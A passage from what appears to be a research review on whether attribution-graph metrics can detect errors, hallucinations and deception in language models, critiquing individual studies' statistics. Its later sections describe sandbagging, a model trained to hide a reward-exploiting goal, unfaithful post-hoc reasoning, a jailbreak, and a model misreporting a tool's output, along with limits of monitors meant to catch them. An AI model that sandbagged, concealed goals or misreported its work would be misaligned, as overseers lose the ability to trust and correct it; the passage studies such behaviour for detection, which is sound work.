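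To check that judgment, four of the researchers labeled about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps themselves. They agreed with the larger model on 84.1% of them. That sounds high, but when most steps are right, two careless labelers who nearly always answer "correct" will also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 78% of the steps. The human labelers did only moderately well among themselves, with a kappa of 0.42.

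Most disagreements concerned steps that came after an earlier mistake. For example, if a model wrongly computes 15 + 7 as 23 and then correctly doubles 23, it is unclear whether the second step counts as correct. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step, so the final labels are probably better than the kappa indicates. They report no kappa for GSM8K, where interpretation errors are harder to judge than calculation errors.

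The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.759 on the Boolean steps, 0.925 on arithmetic and 0.702 on GSM8K. The best of ten simpler scores, computed from the model's output probabilities or activations, reached 0.588, 0.765 and 0.626. Most of the ten did little better than guessing, so the classifier's margin is less impressive than it looks. At a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37% of correct steps on arithmetic and about 80% on the other two tasks (FPR@95).

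Zhao and colleagues suggest that arithmetic went so much better because a model solves such structured problems in nearly the same way each time, which makes deviations easy to spot. But Boolean problems are just as structured. A simpler explanation for the gap between the two is that the classifier had only about 200 wrong Boolean steps to learn from. The Boolean result also depends on the type of classifier. With the same metrics, a random forest (another method based on decision trees) reached only 0.617, while logistic regression, which adds up the weighted metrics, reached 0.764. Logistic regression was also the best of the three classifiers on GSM8K, at 0.738, so any useful signal there doesn't seem to require complicated combinations of metrics.

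### How much of the signal comes from the graph's shape

Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic classifier with one family of metrics left out at a time.

| Metrics used | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 0.925 | 0.371 |
| Without topological metrics | 0.909 | 0.392 |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 0.445 |
| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 0.491 |

Removing density, centrality and path length hurt the classifier least. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, at least on this task, the state of key features matters more than the graph's overall structure. The test measures only what the other two families of metrics cannot replace, so topological metrics may still carry information. The families overlap, since a graph with more nodes usually has more edges too. Zhao and colleagues do not report a classifier that used only topological metrics, which would have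 tested their value more directly.

For GSM8K, the paper plots five metrics, including density and the total number of active features, and reports a medium to large difference between right and wrong steps on each. By the usual convention, that means the averages are about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a single metric with such a difference would have an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71. The whole fingerprint reached 0.70, so one good metric might do nearly as well as the full list. The number of active features is a measure of graph size, and the paper doesn't compare graphs matched for size, so the other metrics may separate right from wrong steps partly because they vary with size.

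Harder problems could produce a similar effect. Llama answered 94.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly when they had three operators but only 52.8% when they had ten, so a classifier could score well just by recognizing long expressions. But when Zhao and colleagues compared the methods separately on problems with five, seven and ten operators, theirs kept its lead at each length. Problem length therefore doesn't fully explain the lead, although the steps within a single problem can still differ in difficulty.

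For the main results, the researchers built each graph at the last token of a step. For comparison, they also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had started the step being judged. With these earlier graphs, AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and from 0.759 to 0.687 on the Boolean problems. On GSM8K it was nearly the same (0.702 for the later graphs and 0.703 for the earlier ones), though the later graphs had better FPR@95. The researchers see a consistent advantage for the later position and suggest that the signs of an error are complete only once the model has finished the step.

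But the classifier did surprisingly well on the earlier graphs, from before the error appeared. Part of what it detects must therefore be that an error is likely. Such advance warning could be useful in a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that faulty computations have a distinctive structure, since a difficult step may produce an unusual graph whether or not the model gets it right.

The later graph also doesn't trace the mistake itself. An attribution graph explains the token the model predicts next. If a step ends in "15 + 7 = 23", a graph built at "23" explains what the model writes after that number. It can include features left over from the faulty addition, but only if they influence the next token. A graph built one token earlier would show why the model chose 23.

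### Whether the metrics transfer between tasks

If reasoning errors had a common structure, a classifier trained on one task should recognize them in another. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of their three tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each, with training tasks in rows and test tasks in columns.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
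| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best simpler score | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

Some of the signal carried over between the two synthetic tasks, arithmetic and Boolean problems, but almost none did to or from GSM8K. The classifier trained on GSM8K and tested on Boolean problems had an AUROC slightly below 0.5, as did the one trained on Boolean problems and tested on GSM8K, which means that right steps tended to receive higher error scores than wrong ones. The graph classifier beat the best simpler score, which needed no training on the task, in only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean problems.

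Zhao and colleagues conclude that each type of error has its own structural signature. That may be true, but the typical number of nodes or density may also differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to errors, such as the length of the text. A classifier that learned to flag graphs with more than 900 nodes, for example, would then fail on a task where nearly all graphs exceed that number, even if wrong steps had larger graphs than correct ones in both tasks. Expressing each metric relative to its average for the task would help distinguish the two explanations.

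Training on all three tasks at once restored most of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, though not on the Boolean problems. One classifier can therefore cover several known tasks. But a monitor of a general-purpose model usually faces tasks missing from its training data, and this result doesn't show that the classifier would work on them.

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to code. They had Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, write short programs in Python, Java and C++, and built a graph for each line. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled the lines as correct or incorrect. A gradient boosting classifier trained and tested on the same language reached an AUROC of 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, against at most 0.591 for the simpler scores. So the approach isn't limited to Llama or mathematics. However, Zheng Zhao is first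 author of the earlier paper and joint first author of this one, so this is not an independent replication. No unconnected group appears to have repeated either study on its original tasks.

Transfer was weak here too. A classifier trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 0.532 and 0.622. On average, it kept only about a third of its margin over guessing, even though the tasks and the model were the same. He and colleagues call the results robust generalization because the classifier beat one of the simpler scores each time.

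The two papers also differ in where right and wrong cases fall when the metrics are projected onto two dimensions. In Zhao and colleagues' plots, wrong steps form a dense group inside the wider spread of right ones, whereas in the plots for code, correct lines form the dense group inside the spread of incorrect ones. He and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier finding, because in both papers some regions contain only correct cases. Still, the reversal suggests that having unusual metrics does not simply correspond to being wrong.

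*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found no common structure among errors, using a different kind of attribution graph. Its graphs trace the difference between the scores of a wrong token and a correct alternative back through a model's layers, without transcoders. The study collected failures of the open model Qwen3-0.6B on instruction following, coding and mathematics. For 23 failures that the input tokens alone did not explain, the researchers grouped the graphs by how influence built up from layer to layer and, separately, by where it came from. The two groupings agreed no better than chance.

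Some patterns did hold across all 23 graphs, such as the context having the most influence in the middle layers. But all 23 were of failures, and correct answers might well show the same pattern. Tan and colleagues also graphed larger Qwen3 models on the same 23 cases. Where a larger model preferred the correct token, the context typically supported that token instead of the wrong one, a change of sign that metrics based on absolute values would miss. The most common cause of failure they identified by hand was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, such as the word "commas" in an instruction not to use any. Recognizing this in a graph requires knowing which token is relevant, and a structural metric does not use that information.

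### Correcting errors by changing one feature

A classifier can detect errors from a side effect rather than their cause. To show that their metrics point to causes, Zhao and colleagues used them to repair two arithmetic mistakes.

In one case, Llama had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should first have added the remaining 7. The classifier flagged this step, and an unusually high activation contributed strongly to the flag. The researchers traced this activation to a feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and reran the model from the point before the mistake, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

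In the other case, (−(5 + (4 × 9))), the model computed 41 correctly but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. The researchers suspected that a signal for multiplication was too weak, so they amplified a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41. He and colleagues report a similar repair in code. Suppressing one feature, which they interpret as a preference for "greedy matching", made Gemma write the correct boundary update in a search algorithm.

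These experiments are good evidence that these features influence what the model writes, but much weaker evidence for the role of graph shape. In each case someone had to find out what a feature meant and decide whether to raise or lower it. Nobody changed the graph's density or path lengths. The metric that led to the first repair was an activation, which is a node statistic. The two arithmetic errors also call for opposite changes to the same concept, because one involves too much multiplication and the other too little, and telling them apart requires knowing what the features mean.

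The first repair may not have corrected the reasoning. A feature in the last layer acts directly on the scores for the next token, so switching off a multiplication feature there makes the word "Multiply" less likely whatever caused the mistake. One could switch off an equally active but unrelated feature as a control, or repeat the repair on a hundred errors and count the successes. Zhao and colleagues report neither test, and they call the result a proof of concept.

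The corresponding experiment for shape would be hard to do. An intervention can only change a graph by changing particular features or connections, so any effect on the answer could be due to what those features represent. Shape may still be a useful symptom of wrong answers, but only if it predicts them reliably.

### Errors in answers from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the passages contain the necessary facts. Guo and colleagues used attribution graphs to investigate why, with questions from three datasets that require facts from several passages: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the answer was correct. For each dataset,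 they compared 500 graphs of correct answers with 500 of incorrect ones.

Guo and colleagues used six metrics: the longest directed path, average degree, density, the shares of "disconnected" and "branch" triples of nodes, and the highest PageRank. In all three collections, the graphs of correct answers had longer paths, denser connections, a smaller share of disconnected triples and a larger share of branch triples. Their highest PageRank was also lower, so no single node dominated as much. The same differences appeared in a second model, Qwen3 8B. Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deep, well-distributed processing, and incorrect ones from shallow processing that depends on a few hubs.

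The six metrics overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the graphs of correct answers had more edges but the same number of nodes, then average degree, density and the share of disconnected triples would all change together. The longest path would also tend to grow, since adding an edge can lengthen it but never shorten it. A difference in edge count alone could therefore produce four of the six results.

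Graph size is a further problem. The nodes in these graphs stand for token positions, so a longer answer or set of passages produces a larger graph. The PageRank scores in a graph sum to one, so the highest score tends to fall as nodes are added. A larger graph also leaves room for longer paths. Neither the main text nor the appendix controls for graph size or answer length.

In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked which character a certain singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. It correctly identified the singer as Tim McGraw but gave his name as the answer instead of the character's. Its written reasoning was one step short, so a shallower graph for this answer might only reflect what a reader could already see in the text.

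The paper's description of detecting "unfaithful" predictions can also mislead, because the labels record only whether the answer was correct. A correct answer that the model remembered from training, without using the documents, would count as faithful.

Guo and colleagues used these differences to build a detector by training a graph transformer, a neural network that takes a whole graph as input. For each collection, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and another 500 for testing, half of them from correct answers. As a baseline, they asked Llama whether its answer was correct and checked whether it gave "Yes" or "No" the higher probability. The detector improved accuracy over this baseline by 11.53% on average.

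It is unclear whether the 11.53% improvement is relative or in percentage points, and the paper gives the accuracies only in a chart. If the yes/no judgment was right 60% of the time, the detector's accuracy would be 71.5% if the improvement is in percentage points, but only 66.9% if it is relative. The improvement may well be relative, because elsewhere the paper describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. The comparison was also uneven, because the detector was trained on hundreds of labeled examples and the yes/no judgment used none.

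We also can't tell from this result how well the six metrics work. The graph transformer received them along with the weight of every edge, the degree and PageRank of every node, and a label for whether each node belonged to the question, the documents or the answer. It also summed values over all nodes, so its predictions could depend on the size of the graph. Guo and colleagues do not report a version that used only the six metrics, or one without them.

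Like Zhao and colleagues, they then tested an intervention. They had noticed that in wrong answers, the question tokens influenced each other less, especially in the early layers, and the question had more influence on parts of the answer that matched the documents. So in the early layers, they multiplied the attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved the attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the attention from the question to the answer. On 667 MuSiQue questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

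This is a larger test than the repair of two arithmetic errors, and the effect is useful. But the adjustment requires knowing which tokens belong to the question and which to the documents. The result supports the view that the model paid too little attention to the question, but not that a deeper or denser graph makes an answer correct. The intervention also acts on attention weights, which an attribution graph takes as given.

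Other work suggests that information can flow normally and still produce a wrong answer. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that repeatedly refine many tokens at once instead of writing one after another. The models had to follow a chain of stated links to the right conclusion, and the researchers measured how much each prompt token supported the correct option over the wrong one. In 69 failures, this support was as concentrated on the correct chain as in 286 successes. The finding counts against assuming that wrong answers generally come from fragmented evidence. It doesn't directly contradict Guo and colleagues, because the models differ from Llama and the scores apply to single tokens instead of whole graphs.

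### Hallucination and which features fire

The only direct test of graph metrics on hallucination appears to use a model that answers questions about images. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Google's Gemma 3-4B-IT and built graphs for 150 of its answers to questions from HaloQuest, a dataset for studying visual hallucination. GPT-5 labeled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct.

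A logistic regression on five metrics reached an AUROC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 in the same test rather than the expected 0.5, which suggests how much chance can affect results with 150 examples. Damianos and colleagues describe the signal as modest and do not claim that it competes with detectors based on the model's output.

The individual metrics offer little support for the idea that errors are shallow. The average path contained 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinations. Guo and colleagues measured the longest path, not the average, so the two results can both be right, but whether errors look shallow evidently depends on how depth is defined. Three metrics did differ significantly. Paths in hallucinations spanned fewer token positions (64.5 on average, against 69.6), and by two related metrics, activity was slightly more concentrated in a few features. Path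 span can grow with text length, and the study did not adjust for this. The two concentration metrics use only feature activations, so they can be computed without the graph's edges.

Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* explains hallucination by which features are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than by the structure of the graph. As described earlier, "can't answer" features make Haiku decline by default, and features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Haiku can hallucinate when it recognizes a name well enough to switch off the refusal but doesn't know the fact the user wants. For example, it might recognize a scientist's name and then invent the title of a paper.

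A model can hallucinate when it recognizes a name but doesn't retrieve the specific fact. In both this case and a correct answer, the known-entity features have suppressed the "can't answer" features, and a standard graph doesn't show this because it omits inactive features. The two answers differ in whether features for the specific fact also support the output. If those features are missing, the output might depend on many weak, general features, which would make the graph larger and more diffuse. This would be the opposite of the concentration that Guo and colleagues and Damianos and colleagues found in wrong answers, so a metric tuned to one kind of hallucination could miss the other. A researcher who can read the features can check more directly whether the model recognized the name without retrieving the fact.

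There seems to be no published test of transcoder-based graph metrics on plain factual questions, which would be the natural place to compare the two approaches. The closest studies use other kinds of graph. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) builds graphs from attention weights and measures their Ricci curvature, which identifies edges that form narrow bridges between groups of nodes. It reports such bottlenecks in hallucinated answers from three families of models, and a simple linear classifier on its metrics outperformed other attention-based methods. But the metrics that indicated hallucination varied by family, so a monitor would need retraining for each. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses graphs of correlated neurons and finds that they predict hallucination better than averaged word meanings do in all three models tested. The paper presents this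 as evidence that the graphs contain relevant information, not as a competitive detector.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) combines both kinds of information in CHARM, a neural network that takes attention weights as edges and the model's activations as node properties. CHARM outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks. Adding the activations seemed to help with hallucinations that don't involve a source text in the prompt. Based on Lindsey and colleagues' account, the content of the nodes should matter most for this type.

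## Do graph metrics detect deception?

No published study appears to have compared the centrality, modularity or path length of attribution graphs for deceptive and honest outputs. The closest work examines a different kind of network, uses attribution graphs to find features, or tries to detect written reasoning that misdescribes the model's computation.

### Attention heads and deliberate underperformance

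Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied it with a method borrowed from brain research. They gave four open models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. One prompt asked for correct answers, and another gave the model an incentive to answer incorrectly. In their networks, each node is an attention head, and an edge links two heads whose outputs vary together across the questions. They kept the strongest 25% of links for each prompt, so the networks had equal density.

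They then used a separate set of honest answers to divide the heads into communities, and measured the share of each head's possible links that led to its own community. In Mistral-24B, this share fell from 7.0% with the honest prompt to 5.9% with the sandbagging prompt. It fell by 6% to 18% of its honest value in all 16 comparisons, which tested four models with four algorithms for finding communities.

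The 16 comparisons are not fully independent, because each model contributes only one pair of networks. The communities also came from honest answers, so they might fit any other way of processing the questions less well. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.31 to 1.66 for sandbagging, which suggests that wording alone doesn't explain the drop. But a model that openly gives wrong answers, for example to write the incorrect options for a multiple-choice quiz, might show the same drop without deceiving anyone.

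The change seems to involve heads that contribute to sandbagging. When Niyigaba and colleagues switched off the heads that had lost the most links within their community, the sandbagging models answered more questions correctly. The gain was larger than the average from switching off the same number of random heads, even when the random heads came from the same layers or had similar numbers of links. Accuracy with the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

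Still, this method can't monitor individual outputs. Each edge is a correlation across hundreds of questions, so a single answer has no network to measure. At best, the method could help an evaluator compare large batches of answers.

### Edge counts as a guide to features

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used transcoder-based attribution graphs in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 100 prompts about keeping a secret. In a typical prompt, the system message (the operator's instructions) contains a random string and tells the model to keep it hidden, and the user then asks for it. Starting from words such as "private" and "hidden", the researchers followed the edges by hand toward the output and noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept the 112 features for which changing the activation flipped the model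 between revealing the string and withholding it.

Next they combined the graphs. For the ten most frequent features, they kept every connection that occurred in at least 30% of the prompts and counted how often each feature acted as an input to another. Two features, which they labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each accounted for 60% of the inputs by their count, compared with an average of 16% for the others.

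This count is a simple form of centrality, and it picked out influential features. Suppressing the two together made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. The 28 possible pairs of the other eight features managed this in 45.8% of cases on average. Strengthening the chosen pair had a weaker effect, turning 17.3% of revealing replies into withholding ones, against 3.7% for the other pairs. (The paper gives p < 0.001 for both comparisons. But even the best result out of 29 pairs has a p-value of about 0.03 by rank alone, so the lower figure must rest on an assumption about the distribution of the results.)

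The interventions were also very strong. To suppress a feature, Lim and colleagues subtracted five times its activation, leaving it at minus four times its original value. Transcoder features are normally zero or positive, so the model never produces such values on its own. When they strengthened all ten features, 21% of revealing replies became withholding ones, as expected, but half of the withholding replies changed to reveal the string. Part of the effect may therefore be general disruption of the model. The control features all came from the same list of 112, so we don't know what equally strong interventions on unrelated features would do.

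The bigger problem is the paper's definition of deception. It defines deception as intentionally withholding information because of an explicit instruction, and labels every reply that doesn't reveal the secret word as deceptive. A refusal such as "I can't share that" would therefore get the same label as a lie such as "There is no secret word", even though the refusal creates no false belief and does what the operator asked. A monitor trained on these labels could raise an alarm whenever an assistant properly protected a customer's password.

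The researchers used the graphs to find features, not to score outputs. The paper doesn't compare the shapes of graphs for replies that withheld the string with those for replies that revealed it. Arora and colleagues used their automated system for a similar purpose, and it found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that produced harmful medical advice.

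*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) comes closer to a structural score. It multiplies the edge weights along a path and measures how much the product changes when an attacker alters the prompt. This requires the unaltered prompt. The equivalent for deception would be a graph of the honest answer to the same question, which isn't available when a monitor is given only the deceptive answer.

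### Comparing written reasoning with traced reasoning

Shen and colleagues score individual outputs, but for unfaithful reasoning rather than deception. For each sentence in a chain of thought, their detector, CIE-Scorer, picks a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what follows. It then builds a small attribution graph for the sentence, which a graph neural network condenses into a vector. It computes a second vector by averaging the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence's tokens.

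The detector now has two descriptions of the same chain of thought and turns each into a graph whose nodes are sentences. An edge runs from every sentence to the next, and further edges link earlier sentences to later ones with similar vectors. The score is the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two graphs:

$$\min_{\pi} \left[ (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,k} \pi_{ik} \, \lVert x_i - y_k \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{i,k} \sum_{j,l} \pi_{ik} \, \pi_{jl} \, (a_{ij} - b_{kl})^2 \right]$$

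Here $x_i$ and $y_k$ are sentence vectors from the first and second graph, $a_{ij}$ and $b_{kl}$ are the strengths of the links between sentences in each, and $\pi_{ik}$ is how much of sentence $i$ in the first graph the matching assigns to sentence $k$ in the second. The distance is the smallest total mismatch any matching can achieve. Mismatch increases when paired sentences differ in content, or when two sentences have a strong link in one graph while their partners have a weak link in the other. The weight $\alpha$, usually 0.5, balances these two kinds of mismatch. Suppose the third sentence of a solution seems to build on the second, but its traced computation resembles only that of the first. Pairing each sentence with its counterpart then leaves a mismatch in the links, which increases the distance.

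Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's chains of thought from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which people labeled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark covers logic (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). The table gives accuracy and then F1, both in percent. F1 is high only if a detector catches most unfaithful chains and is usually right when it flags one.

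| Method | AQuA | LogicQA | HLE-Bio | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 77.0 / 72.8 | 69.0 / 60.8 | 78.0 / 79.7 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues' graph metrics | 63.0 / 62.8 | out of memory | out of memory | 68.0 / 66.7 |
| Language model judging the text | 73.7 / 70.3 | 52.9 / 59.4 | 70.2 / 69.2 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
| Inserting mistakes into the reasoning | 71.6 / 66.7 | 57.5 / 47.9 | 46.4 / 51.6 | 51.1 / 60.7 |
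| Tracking the answer's probability | 53.2 / 30.8 | 33.0 / 45.9 | 64.3 / 76.2 | 38.9 / 50.5 |

CIE-Scorer did best on all four datasets, beating the next-best method by 3.3 to 11.5 points in accuracy and 1.4 to 4.2 points in F1. The second row is more relevant to structural metrics, because it may be the only test of density, centrality and similar measures on anything close to dishonesty. The results are unimpressive. On AQuA, the metrics were 10.7 points less accurate than a language model that only read the text. On TruthfulQA, they were 6.9 points more accurate, but their F1 was slightly lower. Zhao and colleagues designed the metrics for single steps with clear right and wrong answers, so this task was harder than the intended one.

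The methods may not have been evaluated in exactly the same way. On TruthfulQA, the accuracies of all ten methods that don't use circuits correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 90, such as 55 for the language-model judge. The two circuit-based results, 78.0% and 68.0%, do not. Either the methods were tested on different sets of examples, or the circuit-based figures are averages over several runs.

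It is also unclear how much of CIE-Scorer's success comes from the shape of attribution graphs. The distance compares graphs of sentences, and the attribution graphs affect it only through the vectors that the neural network learned to produce. Removing this network lowered average accuracy across the datasets from 75.5% to 65.5%, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that the structure of the circuits matters. But this also removes a trained component, so keeping the network and shuffling the edges of the attribution graphs would be a cleaner test. Choosing tokens by uncertainty alone lowered accuracy just as much, so the choice of what to trace was at least as important. Removing either kind of edge between sentences lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

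Some of what the detector learned carried over between subjects. After training on TruthfulQA, it kept 90.5% of its usual F1 on LogicQA, or about 55%, which is still below the language-model judge's score. Most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the usual F1.

Shen and colleagues also separated two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. In a spurious chain, the individual steps look sensible but don't really connect to the question or the answer. Spurious chains correlated more strongly with differences in the links between sentences (0.61) than with differences in content (0.24), while post-hoc reasoning correlated more strongly with content (0.58) than with links (0.22). Post-hoc reasoning, the kind that showed up mainly in content, is more like deception because it presents a justification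 that isn't the real reason.

Unfaithful reasoning and deception can occur separately. A model may give a wrong description of its own computation without having a more accurate one, just as people give sincere but wrong reasons for their choices. A model can also reason faithfully and still deceive the user, for example by writing "I'll tell the user it's Houston, although it's Austin" in its reasoning and then doing so.

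### What graphs have shown in individual cases

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for a clear case of a model working backward from a suggested answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked out an answer of 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote down 0.8 as if it had. The graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's hint of 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning changed to match.

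For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked for the square root of 0.64, and this graph showed Haiku actually computing the square root of 64. At this level of description the two graphs are similar, since each combines a number from the prompt with an arithmetic operation to produce an 8. The reasoning in the other graph is unfaithful because the number came from the user's proposed answer, and recognizing this requires knowing what the nodes mean. Because the method freezes attention, that graph also couldn't show why Haiku turned to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that signs of unfaithfulness that hold across prompts could be the basis for an automatic classifier, but they did not test one.

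Anthropic has since used attribution graphs in an alignment assessment, which is pre-release testing for unwanted goals and behavior. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was lying deliberately.

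The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it wrote its report, attention to the tool's result promoted 492, but attention to its own earlier computation promoted 491 and had the stronger effect. The verdict still depends on which token one examines. The deception features became active on the tokens after "491", and a second model, trained to describe activations in words, also described the reply as deceptive at that point. Anthropic concludes that the model substituted the number without intending to deceive, then recognized the discrepancy and represented its own behavior as misleading.

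This investigation explained a single suspicious transcript, and researchers had to read the features to do it. Anthropic has used a simpler method for monitoring at scale. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a program that sampled transcripts during training and flagged those on which features for deception, unsafe behavior and similar concepts were unusually active (in the top 1% of a reference set). Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. The card's list of recurring interpretability methods doesn't include attribution graphs.

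### Does lying have a shape?

A model that misleads someone by giving Houston as the capital of Texas arguably has to do more work than one that answers honestly, because it must retrieve Austin, suppress it and find a plausible substitute. Its graph should then contain the honest path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", a negative edge that suppresses "say Austin", and a branch that leads to "say Houston". That would mean more nodes and perhaps longer paths. The sandbagging experiment gives this idea some support, as do the brain-imaging studies that Niyigaba and colleagues cite as their motivation, which found different connectivity between brain regions when people told the truth and when they lied.

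However, many honest tasks also require a model to set aside one answer and give another. A model has to set Austin aside to name a Texas city that isn't the capital, or to write dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. In the Opus 4.6 case, too, two answers competed and the model gave one of them, apparently without intending to deceive. So a graph metric would have to distinguish lying from every other task in which the model knows one answer and gives another. A test that compares lies only with straightforward true answers can't show that it does.

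The step that would reveal the deception may also be missing from the graph. If the model suppresses "say Austin" completely, the feature drops out of a standard graph, as Haiku's "can't answer" features do. If the suppression is only partial, metrics based on absolute values count the suppression as support.

A lie could even require less computation than the truth. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training, and to conceal this goal. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features that represented the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, which training had connected directly to chocolate, contributed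 most. If training rewards a lie often enough, it might similarly create direct connections that produce the lie, and the graph would then be short and simple.

In the same model, a feature for the reward models' biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the topic. Its activity could help an auditor discover the hidden goal, but a monitor couldn't use it to identify which outputs the goal had affected.

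On current evidence, what the features represent looks like a better guide to deception than how they are connected. The post-hoc reasoning result, the cosine example and the Opus 4.6 case all support this, though none is a direct test.

### How to know that an output is deceptive

A direct test would need outputs reliably labeled as deceptive or honest, which are hard to get. To call "Houston" a lie, researchers need evidence that the model represented Austin as the capital of Texas. If the model always answers "Austin" when asked the same question in a neutral setting, it has presumably learned the fact, but the fact may not have been active when it wrote "Houston". Evidence from inside the model could help, but if researchers use deception features to label the outputs, a monitor that relies on the same features will look more accurate than it is.

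Instructing the model to lie makes labeling much easier, because the researchers know what they asked for. But the instruction also changes the graph by adding tokens to the prompt and activating features for lying or secrecy, and a classifier could learn to recognize these instead of the lie. Good results on prompted lies therefore may not carry over to a model that deceives without being told to.

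*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that deceptive behavior alone doesn't prove that a model has a deceptive mechanism, and that even a proven mechanism doesn't show whose objective it serves. If the prompt, the training or the software around the model explains the behavior, the behavior is not evidence that the model has a deceptive goal of its own. A monitor can be useful even when the origin of the deception is unknown, since a false statement may do harm whatever its origin. But the origin affects whether test cases resemble the cases the monitor will be used on.

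*The Point of No Return* (2026) offers more realistic examples of deception, drawn from five environments in which a model has an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Each environment's rules determine mechanically whether a response is labeled deceptive. To find when the model commits to deceiving, the paper cuts off the model's reasoning at successive points, samples many continuations from each and measures the share that end in deception. If that share jumped from 10% to 90% after one sentence, that sentence would be a natural place to build an attribution graph.

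Sampling from the same starting text would also give honest and deceptive outputs with identical prompts, which removes the problem of the added instruction. But at the token where two samples first differ, the model has processed the same text in both, so its computation and attribution graph are the same, and only the random draw of the next token differs. A graph metric at that point could at most estimate the risk of deception. Distinguishing the deceptive output from the honest one would require graphs of later tokens, when the texts already differ.

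## Do graph metrics add anything to simpler and cheaper signals?

Graph metrics may add a little, but no published study seems to have compared them with simpler signals in a way that would settle the question. A metric can predict errors and still be useless to a monitor if it adds no information beyond the length of the text or the model's own confidence. Psychologists use the term "incremental validity" for how much a new test improves on predictions from existing tests. Attribution graphs take a lot of compute, while some simpler signals take almost none.

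A graph metric can predict errors without adding anything to a simpler signal. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 short questions wrong and 40 of 100 long ones, and every long question produces a large graph and every short question a small one. Graph size then has an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting wrong answers, the same as Zhao and colleagues' classifier achieved on school math problems. But anyone who already knows the length of the question learns nothing more about errors from graph size. Text length is a confounder here, much as head motion is in brain scans.

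### Two ways to test what a metric adds

A nested comparison uses two models, one of which has all the inputs of the other plus the graph metrics:

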